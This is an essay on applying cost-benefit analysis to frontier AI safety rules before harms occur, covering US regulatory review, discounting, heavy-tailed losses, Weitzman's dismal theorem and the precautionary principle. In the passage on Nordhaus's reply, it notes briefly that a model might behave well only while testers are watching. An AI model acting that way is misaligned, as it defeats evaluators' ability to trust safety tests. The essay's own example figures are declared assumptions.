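# Cost-Benefit Analysis for AI Safety Rules Before the Products Exist

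## What cost-benefit analysis asks of an AI safety rule

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to compare everything a rule will cost society with everything society will gain from it, in money where possible. Officials set out the comparison in an impact assessment, which accompanies the proposed rule and is called a regulatory impact analysis in the United States. The White House has required one for most large federal regulations since the early 1980s, and the United Kingdom and the European Union have their own requirements.

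Cost-benefit analysis developed around things that already existed. Analysts working on a rule for cars or power plants can count the cars or plants, look up the accidents and ask manufacturers what a repair costs. They have much less to count with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those not yet released. A government that wants a safety rule in place before a dangerous model appears has to write it before the harm has happened even once. In such cases, regulators can work backwards from a rule's cost to the benefit it would need, collect probabilities from specialists, borrow values from other markets, or describe in words what they cannot count. Each of these methods replaces part of the standard procedure, so this section starts with that procedure.

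### The steps

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), on emission standards for oil and gas wells, is a recent example of the exercise with plenty of data behind it. An agency doing such an analysis works through roughly these steps:

1. The agency explains why government should act at all. Usually it points to a market failure. With AI the likely one is that a developer releasing an unsafe model bears only part of the damage, while people who never dealt with the developer bear the rest.
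2. It fixes the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. Every later number is a difference from the baseline. If developers would have done half of the testing anyway, that half is neither a cost nor a benefit of the rule.
3. It lists alternatives, such as a stricter version, a looser one, or a different instrument like disclosure or liability, and measures each against the same baseline.
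4. It estimates costs. EPA's analysts began with the well sites of a base year, projected future sites, assigned equipment to them and attached a compliance cost to the work the standards call for.
5. It estimates benefits by tracing a chain from the rule to something people care about. For an air rule the chain runs from equipment to emissions, from emissions to ozone, and from ozone to illness and death.
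6. It discounts future amounts to their present value. At 3 percent a year, a cost of $500 million ten years away counts as about $372 million today. EPA's analysts brought effects from 2027 to 2050 back to 2025 in this way.
7. It subtracts. If B and C are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate, the net benefit is the sum over all years of (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ.

Many safety rules prevent deaths, and an agency must put a money value on preventing them before it can subtract compliance costs from benefits. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount regulators assign to preventing one expected death. They infer it from how much people pay to reduce small risks or accept as compensation for taking them. If a rule lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million people, it prevents ten expected deaths, and the agency counts ten times the VSL as a benefit.

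In a cost-benefit analysis of an AI safety rule, "benefits" and "costs" refer to the effects of the rule, not of the technology. Good that AI would have done without the rule therefore counts as a cost, and harm that the rule prevents counts as a benefit. If testing delays a model by three months, and the model would have helped chemists find a drug, the three months without the drug are a cost of the rule. A cyberattack that the rule prevents is a benefit. A paper on state and local AI regulation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, includes in a rule's long-run cost the products and innovations that never materialize because of it. This is correct accounting, but it means that both columns contain things nobody will ever observe, such as the product that did not appear and the accident that did not happen. An analyst who insists on counting one has no good reason to leave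 out the other.

The effects an analyst leaves out can decide the result. *Reforming regulation* (Leiserson, 2026) gives an example from tax policy. In 2024, the US Treasury announced actions against a tax-avoidance strategy used by large partnerships, and expected the actions to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one part of the initiative, its cost-benefit analysis found a single material effect, a saving of $163 million in compliance costs. The analysis did not count the tax revenue because, by convention, a payment from one party to another has no net cost or benefit. Leiserson wants to exempt only tax and transfer rules, and thinks the conventions suit many environmental rules. A safety rule is not a transfer, but its benefits can be left out by accident, because avoided catastrophes are harder to quantify than compliance costs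 and an effect without a number is easy to read as zero.

### What a rule written in advance lacks

EPA's staff could start from 2023 production data on wells, but nobody has comparable data for the AI models of 2029. The cost of a testing rule depends on how many models developers will train, how long each test takes and how much a month's delay costs. The cost of delay depends in turn on what the models can do. Developers learn much of that only after training, and they learn how people will use a model only after its release.

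There is also almost no accident record. A car regulator can compare crash deaths in vehicles with and without a device, but frontier AI has not yet caused a mass-casualty disaster, and a few years without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of such a disaster were 1 in 1,000 each year, five years would pass without one 99.5 percent of the time. If the chance were 1 in 50, which most people would find alarming, five years would still pass without one about 90 percent of the time. The record so far is consistent with both, and it covers models less capable than the ones an advance rule is for.

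The baseline, or what developers would do without the rule, is also unstable. An analysis of oil wells can reasonably project to 2050, but in AI the baseline can change within months because of a new model, a competitor's release or a promise made at the White House. Review and public comment take longer than that, so an analyst may have to redo the baseline between the draft and the final version, which would change the estimates of both costs and benefits.

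AI developers hold most of the available evidence. They know how their unreleased models behave in internal tests, what those tests cost and how well they guard the models against theft. A regulator can ask them for this information, but they will have to pay for the rule, and the regulator has few independent sources to check their answers against. Oil and gas wells are different because many firms own them and outsiders can measure the leaks.

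### Who has to do the exercise

In the United States, presidential orders require agencies to do cost-benefit analysis. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 combined cost-benefit analysis with White House review of regulations in 1981. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force (Shapiro 2025, *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*). The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office inside the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the rules. Agencies send it a draft before they publish a proposal and again before the final rule.

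Reagan's order required the benefits of a rule to outweigh its costs. Clinton's softer wording requires the benefits to justify the costs. The difference matters when benefits are hard to measure, because an official can reason that a benefit without a price justifies a cost, but would find it much harder to show that it outweighs one. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, restated Clinton's standard for the second Trump administration, writing that agencies may issue regulations "only upon a reasoned determination that benefits justify costs."

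"Economically significant" rules require the full analysis. As of this July, OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines them as rules that have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or a material adverse effect on such things as productivity, jobs, public health or safety. President Biden raised the dollar threshold to $200 million in 2023 through Executive Order 14094, but President Trump revoked that order, which the Economic Policy Institute regrets in *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. A testing mandate for frontier developers would probably meet either dollar threshold.

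In February 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14215 also extended White House review to independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which had long been exempt. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out these regulators' duties under the Clinton order. An AI rule from the Federal Trade Commission would now go through the same review as one from the Department of Commerce.

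A separate manual, Circular A-4, which OMB issued in September 2003, explains how to do the analysis. Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of its attempted replacement, calls it a durable framework that had served six administrations, but thought research had advanced enough by 2023 to warrant a substantial update. The Biden administration published one on November 9, 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* lists the main changes, and at least three would have affected an AI rule. The default discount rate fell from 3 and 7 percent to 2.0 percent, which gave distant harms more weight. Analysts could give extra weight to poorer people's gains and losses. They could also consider effects worldwide, whereas under the 2003 text they concentrate on effects on US citizens and residents.

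The revision lasted little more than a year. The Trump administration withdrew it in early 2025 and went back to the 2003 text, which an archived Biden-era page, OMB's *Regulatory Matters*, still lists as superseded and rescinded. OMB had also revised Circular A-94, its guidance on federal spending, along the same lines, and Robinson noted in 2025, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, that nobody had rescinded that revision. As long as that remains true, analysts would use one manual to judge a government program that pays for AI testing and another to judge a rule that makes developers pay for the same testing.

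The most recent significant guidance is an October 2025 OMB memo on removing rules, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*. In it, Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, cut the review of deregulatory actions from the usual limit of 90 days to a presumptive 28, or 14 if the agency considers the old rule plainly unlawful. According to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025), the memo also presumptively waives several analyses that agencies would otherwise have to do. Clark also encouraged agencies to count "private-conduct liberty benefits," the value of leaving people and firms free to pursue their own ends, and to describe these benefits in words when they can't quantify them. A writer for Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, objects that these are ordinary gains from cheaper or more plentiful goods, and that the agency presumably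 already counted their loss as a cost when it made the rule.

Shapiro reads the memo as an instruction to turn a blind eye when analysis shows that deregulation is costly. That goes somewhat beyond the text, since Clark told agencies to quantify wherever they can and reminded them that the Supreme Court expects it. He allowed purely qualitative analysis for cases like the use of the American flag on wine labels, but said a rule on pesticide disposal needs numbers. A frontier AI rule fits neither example well, because its stakes are like those of the pesticide rule but the available data are closer to those for the flag rule. Still, the memo leaves an AI rule easier to repeal than to make. Clark invited agencies to reopen rules whose costs and benefits have not turned out as predicted, and ten years without a disaster could mean either that a rule against rare disasters worked or that it was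 never needed. As of early December 2026, the White House appears to have issued no newer guidance on cost-benefit methods.

Britain and the European Union apply cost-benefit analysis earlier, to proposed legislation as well as to the rules that ministries make under it. British departments write an impact assessment for significant regulatory measures, using the method in the Treasury's *Green Book*. The European Commission writes one for its major proposals, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft assessment. These assessments can still miss an AI provision. The Commission assessed its proposal for the AI Act in 2021, but lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose AI models during later negotiations, so the assessment did not cover the part of the law most relevant to frontier AI.

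### Routes that avoid the federal test

A US executive order binds federal agencies but not the states or Congress, whose statutes need no cost-benefit analysis. The frontier AI rules that American developers face have mostly come from the states. California and New York enacted statutes in 2025 that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI. The legislators argued about cost, but no White House reviewer asked them for a baseline or an estimate of net benefit.

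Voluntary commitments avoid the test too. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), describes one set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A federal rule with much the same content would have needed an impact assessment.

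These routes also affect the federal test, because they move the baseline. An agency that had drafted an outside-testing rule in August 2026 could have compared it with developers choosing their own checks. By February 2027 it will have to compare the rule with whatever the auditors are doing by then, and the same rule will look cheaper and less useful. How much less useful depends on whether the companies keep promises that nobody can enforce. No data yet supports assuming either full compliance or none. An analyst who assumes full compliance will find almost no benefit from the rule, while one who assumes none will credit it with safety work that would have happened anyway.

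### Could the test stop a frontier AI rule?

In mid-2024, one researcher concluded that the cost-benefit test probably would not stop an AI safety rule at either of the two bodies with power to block one, OIRA and the courts. Agencies withdraw only about 6 percent of the rules under review at OIRA. The office can weaken a rule when the analysis supports a weaker version, but most analyses are too thin to support any particular version. The researcher relied on a study by Cecot and Hahn, which found that only 37 of 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 had at least some costs and some benefits quantified. The researcher guessed that fewer than 15 percent of rules come with an analysis good enough for OIRA to use in this way. About 30 percent of rules challenged in court fail, but judges seldom examine the economics closely, and they have accepted unmeasured benefits when agencies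 explained why they could not measure them.

The evidence is slim, as the researcher admitted. Most of the judgments rest on reading or talking to two to four people, and sometimes just one. The interviews on record are with three lawyers. The inquiry also answers a narrower question than the one it started with, because it left out two ways a rule could be stopped without much notice. Staff at the agency drafting the rule may give up on it if it looks bad on paper, and companies or other departments may lobby against it.

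Recent events also weigh against its conclusion. Since 2024 the independent agencies have lost their exemption, and the current administration wants fewer rules. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026) argues that this pushes agencies toward weighing costs and benefits in every rule unless a statute forbids it. The paper cites a 2026 case in which a federal court in Texas threw out a Federal Trade Commission rule on merger filings, in part because the commission had not adequately shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs. It also cites an earlier case in which an appeals court struck down a requirement for GPS trackers on fishing boats, finding the benefits insignificant compared with the financial and privacy costs.

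Graham and Noe both served at OIRA under George W. Bush and warn readers that they may be biased, and a list of cases that agencies lost is weak evidence of how often they lose. But these courts disliked rules whose costs are easy to state and whose benefits are hard to show, and a frontier AI rule fits that description. An agency that expects such a challenge may write a weaker rule, spend another year on the analysis, or decide not to begin, and one of these outcomes is probably more likely than an outright veto.

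### The example rule

The methods are easier to compare when applied to the same rule. The rule below is invented, and no government has proposed it in this form. Its figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

The example rule requires frontier developers to have outsiders test each new model for dangerous abilities, and to secure it against theft and misuse, before releasing it. The rule costs society $500 million a year, including compliance spending and the good uses of AI that it delays or prevents. In return, it might make a disaster less likely. Nobody knows how large such a disaster would be, so the example uses three sizes. It counts only deaths, valued at a round $13 million each.

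| Deaths in the disaster | Loss at $13 million per death |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $130 billion |
| 1 million | $13 trillion |
| 1 billion | $13 quadrillion |

The round figure is close to the US Department of Transportation's VSL for 2024, $13.7 million, which would raise every loss in the table by about 5 percent. That hardly matters when the largest harm is 100,000 times the smallest. The $13 quadrillion loss in the last row is harder to trust, because it is roughly a hundred times what the world produces in a year and regulators derive the VSL from small risks to individuals.

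The example counts deaths worldwide, and a billion deaths is about three times the population of the United States. An agency that strictly followed the 2003 circular would include at most about 340 million of them in its main estimate and report the rest separately.

The example rule would cost $500 million a year, five times the threshold for a full analysis. Clark explains that Executive Order 14192 also requires an agency issuing a new significant rule to identify ten existing ones for repeal and offset the new cost in full. The rule's sponsor would therefore have to find $500 million of yearly savings elsewhere, however many lives the rule might save. Rules that serve national security can be exempted, and a rule on securing AI models might qualify. To get the exemption, the agency must produce a cost-benefit analysis showing that better security is the rule's main direct benefit, and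 OIRA must agree that the ordinary requirements do not fit.

The example does not give the likelihood of each disaster in a given year without the rule, or how much testing and security would lower it. An agency needs both numbers, or a way to do without them, before it can state any benefit in dollars.

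## Expected losses, extreme losses and precaution

The expected loss from a set of possible harms is the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its size. If harms of L₁, L₂, … dollars have yearly probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expected loss is p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … dollars a year. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of the smallest disaster in the example, which would cost $130 billion, adds $130 million a year. The benefit of a safety rule is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss.

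Total losses from car crashes are steady because crashes are common and none is enormous, so another year of data barely changes the average. For other risks, much of the expected loss comes from events that will probably never happen. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" when its probability is 5 percent or less. By that standard, a car crash or an early death in any given year is also extremely unlikely, yet people insure against both. By Quiggin's estimate, an analysis that left out outcomes in this range would miss half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change.

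### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed (or "fat-tailed") distribution, the rarest and largest losses account for much or all of the average. In a simple case, P(loss > x) = x₀/x, where x₀ is the smallest loss counted, so doubling x halves the chance of a loss greater than x.

Suppose x₀ is $130 million, the value of ten deaths. The yearly chance of a loss above $130 billion is then 1 in 1,000. For $13 trillion it is 1 in 100,000, and for $13 quadrillion 1 in 100 million. These probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic. An analyst who counts losses up to some cap M, and leaves out anything larger, multiplies each loss by its probability density, x₀/x², and integrates:

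∫ x · (x₀/x²) dx, from x₀ to M, = x₀ ln(M/x₀)

| Largest loss counted | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| $130 billion (10,000 deaths) | $0.90 billion |
| $13 trillion (1 million deaths) | $1.50 billion |
| $13 quadrillion (1 billion deaths) | $2.39 billion |

Every tenfold rise in the cap adds the same amount to the expected loss, 2.3 times x₀ or about $300 million. The total never levels off, so it depends on the cap the analyst chooses. Disasters that cost between $1.3 quadrillion and $13 quadrillion add exactly as much as accidents that cost between $130 million and $1.3 billion, although people have seen many accidents of the smaller size and no AI disaster of the larger size.

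Small changes in the shape of the tail affect the expected loss even more than the cap does. If the chance of exceeding x were (x₀/x)², the expected loss would level off at $260 million as the cap rose, and the billion-death disaster would add almost nothing to it. If the chance were the square root of x₀/x, the expected loss would be about $4 billion with the lowest cap in the table and $1.3 trillion with the highest. An analyst would need to know the exponent, which requires data on large losses.

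Hurricane researchers have damage data from many past storms, but no comparable record exists for AI disasters. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of heavy tails in environmental economics, report that the best-fitting normal distribution gives a storm a 1 percent chance of doing more than $31.1 billion of damage in the United States. Three of 71 storms did more. They also suggest an informal check based on how far new records exceed old ones. A new record in the 100-meter dash is usually close to the old one, as it would be under a thin tail, while a new record loss from a heavy-tailed risk can be far above anything before it.

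Losses have some cap because the world is finite. If everyone alive died, and if the VSL still applied to deaths on that scale, the loss would be about $107 quadrillion, and the expected loss in the first example would rise only to $2.7 billion. But this reassuring result depends on the 1/x formula, which nobody can check.

### What four clean years exclude

No AI system has caused a catastrophe in the roughly four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe were p, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − p)⁴. This falls below 5 percent only when p is above 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only yearly probabilities above about 53 percent, and hardly anyone thought the probability was that high.

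A longer clean record lowers the upper bound on p slowly. Ten clean years would exclude annual probabilities above 26 percent, and a hundred would exclude those above 3 percent. A regulator would have to wait about 3,000 years to exclude a probability of 1 in 1,000. These figures hold only if p stays the same from year to year, which is unlikely while developers keep releasing more capable models.

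An analyst can also begin with a prior, a distribution that expresses what seemed plausible before the data came in, and update it. Someone who starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible will, after four years without a catastrophe, put the chance of one next year at 1 in 6. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000, with about as much confidence as a thousand years of data would give, will end at 1 in 1,004. Both have used the same record correctly, but their answers differ by a factor of 167 because their priors differ.

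### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that this dependence on the starting point can dominate an entire cost-benefit analysis. He called the result the "dismal theorem." Climate change was his main example, but he included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other disasters that might deserve the same treatment.

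The theorem concerns how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit guaranteed in the future. If there is some chance that the future will be desperately poor, a guaranteed unit is worth a lot. Conte and Kelly reduce the premises to four:

1. People are averse to risk, so an extra unit of consumption is worth more to them when they have less. In the standard formula its value at consumption C is C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. With η at 2, a society reduced to a tenth of its present consumption would value an extra unit 100 times as much as it does now.
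2. The growth of consumption, ln C, equals an average plus a scale parameter s multiplied by a standardized random variable. A large s means that outcomes spread widely, including on the bad side.
3. Nobody knows s. The analyst starts from a prior proportional to s^(−k), which gives large values of s little weight but never cuts them off.
4. The analyst has only a finite number of observations, n, from which to learn s.

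If s were known and growth followed a normal distribution, the price of the guaranteed unit would be finite, because the probability of a very poor future would shrink faster than the value of extra consumption there would grow. With s unknown, the analyst has to average over normal distributions of every width, which gives a Student-t distribution with heavier tails. Far out in the bad tail, the probability shrinks only as a power of the fall in ln C, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with that fall, so the price has no upper limit. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes the price finite.

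Weitzman kept the price society should pay finite by putting a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to how much society would pay to lower the risk of its own destruction, a sort of value of a statistical life for civilization. The price still rises without limit as that value rises. In one of his examples, η is 2, a life-ending catastrophe has a probability of 0.5 percent, and the value is 1,000 times present consumption. Society should then give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe. The same formula gives about 33 percent if the value is 100 times consumption, which is closer to ordinary estimates for an individual life. Nobody knows whether either value is right for a civilization.

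This is why cutting off the tail does not fix the calculation. The result is finite, but it depends on where the cut is made, much as in the table above. Weitzman objected in particular to treating small, imprecise probabilities as if they were exactly zero. He still wanted to keep cost-benefit analysis, and thought people should judge case by case how much the theorem matters. He worried less about asteroids than about climate change because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions, whereas nobody has experience with so much greenhouse gas released so quickly. He ranked climate change above the other dangers on his list, including computers, but described this as perhaps little more than raw intuition. Frontier AI resembles climate change more than asteroids by his criteria, because its record is short and nobody can state a convincing upper limit on the damage.

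### Nordhaus's reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but doubted that its conditions hold. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) illustrates those conditions with a building code near an earthquake fault. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year, and decide to forbid building within 100 meters of the fault. They then repeat the analysis with the threshold lowered to 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. Often the distance will hardly change. Sometimes it will grow for a while and then settle, which Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance. Rare events matter a great deal in this case, but the planners can still find a best policy. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, there is no best policy. Nordhaus calls this strong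 tail dominance, and it is the only case the dismal theorem describes.

In a simplified model, Nordhaus found that strong dominance requires risk aversion greater than one plus the exponent of the tail. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. He estimated the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was about 4.2 for economic disasters in general and about 2.4 for the very worst, in which output fell by more than 70 percent. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to exceed 4, whereas Weitzman had used 2.

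He also thought the standard formula for risk aversion breaks down near zero consumption. Taken literally, it implies that humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact had a million zeros after the decimal point. Actual societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing those risks would also be ruinous.

Nordhaus's remaining objection, that the theorem contains no policy, matters most for regulation. The theorem describes how bad the future might be, but an agency needs to know how much a particular rule would improve it. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do should not affect how much we spend on deflection. Similarly, the billion-death disaster could make up most of the expected loss from AI and still justify little spending on the example rule. Outside testers might catch a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen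 but miss one that behaves well only while they are watching.

Later researchers mostly confirmed that the result depends on the details of the model. Conte and Kelly describe work by Newbold and Daigneault, who found that society should pay 10 percent of its consumption each year to eliminate warming if the worst case leaves 0.5 percent of present consumption, and 99 percent if it leaves a ten-millionth. Costello and colleagues assumed fairly modest damage at high temperatures, so in their model people would pay only 3 to 5 percent, whether the upper limit on warming was 20°C or 50°C. Millner showed that a small cut in emissions may be enough if cutting emissions thins the tail effectively enough.

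Weitzman (2009) had answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He cared less about the mathematics than about the simple idea behind it, that we know least about the outcomes with the highest stakes. He added that Nordhaus's own climate model used the formula Nordhaus now called unrealistic, and he saw this as further evidence that results depend on untested assumptions.

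Neither man's evidence transfers well to AI. Nordhaus could use 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C, but AI has no comparable record. His economic disasters were mostly wars and commodity slumps, and data from countries that survived cannot include human extinction. So it remains open whether frontier AI meets the conditions for strong dominance. Weak dominance seems likely, and the earthquake exercise is a practical way to check for it. An agency could calculate the example rule's benefits for the 10,000-death disaster, add the two larger disasters one at a time, and publish all the results. If the result keeps changing, readers should know that before they see a single best estimate.

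### Distant harms and foreign lives

An agency also has to choose a discount rate and decide whose losses to count, and both choices can change the weight of a catastrophe by more than most arguments about its probability. This is what a $13 trillion loss is worth today at the two default rates of the 2003 Circular A-4 and at the 2 percent of its withdrawn replacement, if the rate stays constant:

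| Years until the disaster | At 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.6 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $10.7 trillion |
| 30 | $1.7 trillion | $5.4 trillion | $7.2 trillion |
| 100 | $15 billion | $676 billion | $1.8 trillion |

The highest figure is 1.6 times the lowest at ten years and 120 times the lowest at a hundred years, so people who expect dangerous AI within a decade have little reason to argue about the discount rate. The rate matters more to those who worry about a slow loss of human control over several generations, although the 2003 circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule has important effects on future generations. Discounting affects the comparison of costs and benefits only when years pass between the spending and the harm it prevents. If testing in 2027 prevents a disaster in 2027, the cost and the benefit are discounted equally.

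The effect of geographic scope, unlike that of the discount rate, depends on where the victims live. If all 10,000 deaths in the smallest disaster were American, the national and worldwide counts would be the same. If a billion deaths were spread evenly over the world's 8.2 billion people, about 41 million would be American, and counting only those would reduce the loss from $13 quadrillion to about $540 trillion. The effects of scope and discount rate multiply, so a billion-death disaster a century away weighs nearly 2,900 times as much at 2 percent with a worldwide count as at 7 percent with a national one.

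An agency that counts a rule's benefits worldwide should also count its costs worldwide, or the wider scope will always favor the rule. If American testing delays a model that doctors in India would have used, for example, the agency should count the Indian patients who wait as well as the Indian lives the rule saves.

### Precaution and maximin

All of these calculations need at least rough probabilities. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls their absence a major blind spot of American cost-benefit analysis and says that decision science has no agreed way to address it. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2011) gives an example of officials treating a missing number as zero. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty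 and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) raises the same concern about "runaway AI," new viruses and climate tipping points, which may have no precedent from which to estimate a probability.

The best-known alternative is the precautionary principle. It has more than twenty definitions, and Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, picks out three of increasring strength. Under the weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong version, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists signed at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin in 1998, drops the cost-effectiveness condition and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. Under the strongest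 version, a risky activity must wait until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

The weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle would lead to very different policies for frontier AI. The weak version would allow the example rule if it were cost-effective, but officials would still have to find out whether it was. The strong version would require developers to show that a model is reasonably safe before release. The strongest version would require proof that a model will never cause serious harm. No amount of testing can prove that about a general-purpose model, so in practice this version would be a ban.

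Maximin is a more exact rule. The decision-maker lists the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't use probabilities, which makes it attractive when none are available. In *Maximin* (2020), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA under President Obama, considers it generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, since a government that always guards against the worst case will often make people worse off. He allows four exceptions. In two, the worst case is either fairly likely or so terrible that its expected loss is large anyway, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reach the same answer. The third is a heavy tail, in which very bad outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones.

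The last exception is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Outcomes that nobody has imagined are a further problem. For catastrophic risks of this kind, Sunstein has proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which regulators identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. He warns that eliminating a danger can impose very high costs or destroy very large gains, and he is still not satisfied with the answer. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024), which mentions AI as a possible case, ends with what he calls a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

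Oddly, a strict follower of maximin would reject the example rule however much it lowered the risk of disaster, because maximin ignores probabilities. The rule might make a disaster less likely but not impossible, so the worst outcome is a billion deaths without the rule, and a billion deaths plus a cost of $500 million a year with it. A follower of maximin would favor only measures that remove the worst case altogether, such as a worldwide ban that everyone obeyed. Even then, an opponent could describe a worst case for the ban, such as a pandemic that only advanced AI could have stopped.

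### The risks of the rule itself

That reply to the ban is an instance of a general objection to precaution. Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) argues that there are risks on all sides of a decision, so applying the precautionary principle to all of them would forbid every option, including doing nothing. Broughel's *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 report for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, gives the example of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, European rules on genetically modified organisms delayed it by as much as ten years, and many people in poor countries died as a result. An AI rule could delay a medicine in the same way. A pause could also hold back careful developers while careless or hostile ones carry on.

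The objection is sound against the strong versions of the principle, but the weak version can accommodate it. Kaivanto does this by taking into account two kinds of error, stopping a safe innovation and allowing a harmful one. In his model, regulators should step in when the expected loss from the first error is small relative to that from the second, allow the innovation when it is relatively large, and wait and monitor when it is in between. The size of this middle range depends on how well scientists can tell dangerous innovations from safe ones. If they cannot tell them apart at all, the range disappears, and regulators should avoid whichever error has the higher expected loss.

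This framework favors tests over bans, because a mistaken test costs much less than a mistaken ban. But it compares expected costs, so the regulator still has to find an estimate of the probability of disaster.

### Pascal's mugging

Suppose the example's billion-death disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. Its expected loss is $13 billion, or 26 times the rule's cost. If the chance is one in a trillion, the expected loss is $13,000. No evidence could distinguish these two probabilities, so an advocate can justify almost any rule by choosing the higher one, and every rule by also choosing the size of the disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging," after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money.

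Broughel thinks that advocates of AI regulation use existential risk to end the discussion. For such risks, he would set aside the straightforward cost-benefit calculation and have regulators demand empirical evidence that the problem exists and proof that the proposed solution would work. If a proposal meets both requirements, he thinks there may be good reason to spend heavily on it. He accepts strict precaution for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens.

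Broughel's diagnosis is right about a calculation that rests entirely on a made-up number. An opponent can use the same trick by claiming that the rule has a one-in-a-million chance of blocking the model that would have saved a billion people. Asking for evidence about the mechanism is a reasonable defense. Developers and government institutes now test models for the abilities Broughel mentions, so regulators can have some of this evidence before any disaster.

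But if he means evidence that the catastrophe itself occurs, no rule written in advance could pass. He also makes resilience, meaning adaptation through markets and greater wealth, the default response to AI risk, partly because it is the better approach in four of the eight scenarios he lists and prevention is the better one in none. That count is weak support for the default, because in those four scenarios human-level AI is impossible or harmless, or no policy would work. Where the danger is real and a policy is feasible, either approach might be better according to his own table.

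The name "Pascal's mugging" also fits some claims better than others. The mugger relies on a probability that nobody would take seriously without the promised reward. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They said only that it could happen, and researchers can be wrong about their own field. Still, a risk that more than a third of the researchers surveyed consider plausible is different from one that an advocate invented to win an argument.

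### Large gains against a speculative risk

The legal scholar John McGinnis objects that the gains from AI outweigh an existential risk that remains speculative. At least some of those gains are already visible, and AI might also protect people from other dangers, such as pandemics.

Druzin and colleagues argue against setting a risk aside because it is speculative. They point out that most experts who warn of extinction claim only that the risk is unclear and therefore cannot be dismissed, not that extinction is likely. They argue that states are obliged to regulate AI to reduce this risk, even without scientific agreement on its probability. They base this obligation on the right to life in human rights law, combined with the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. In their view, neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention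 on AI directly addresses the risk of extinction.

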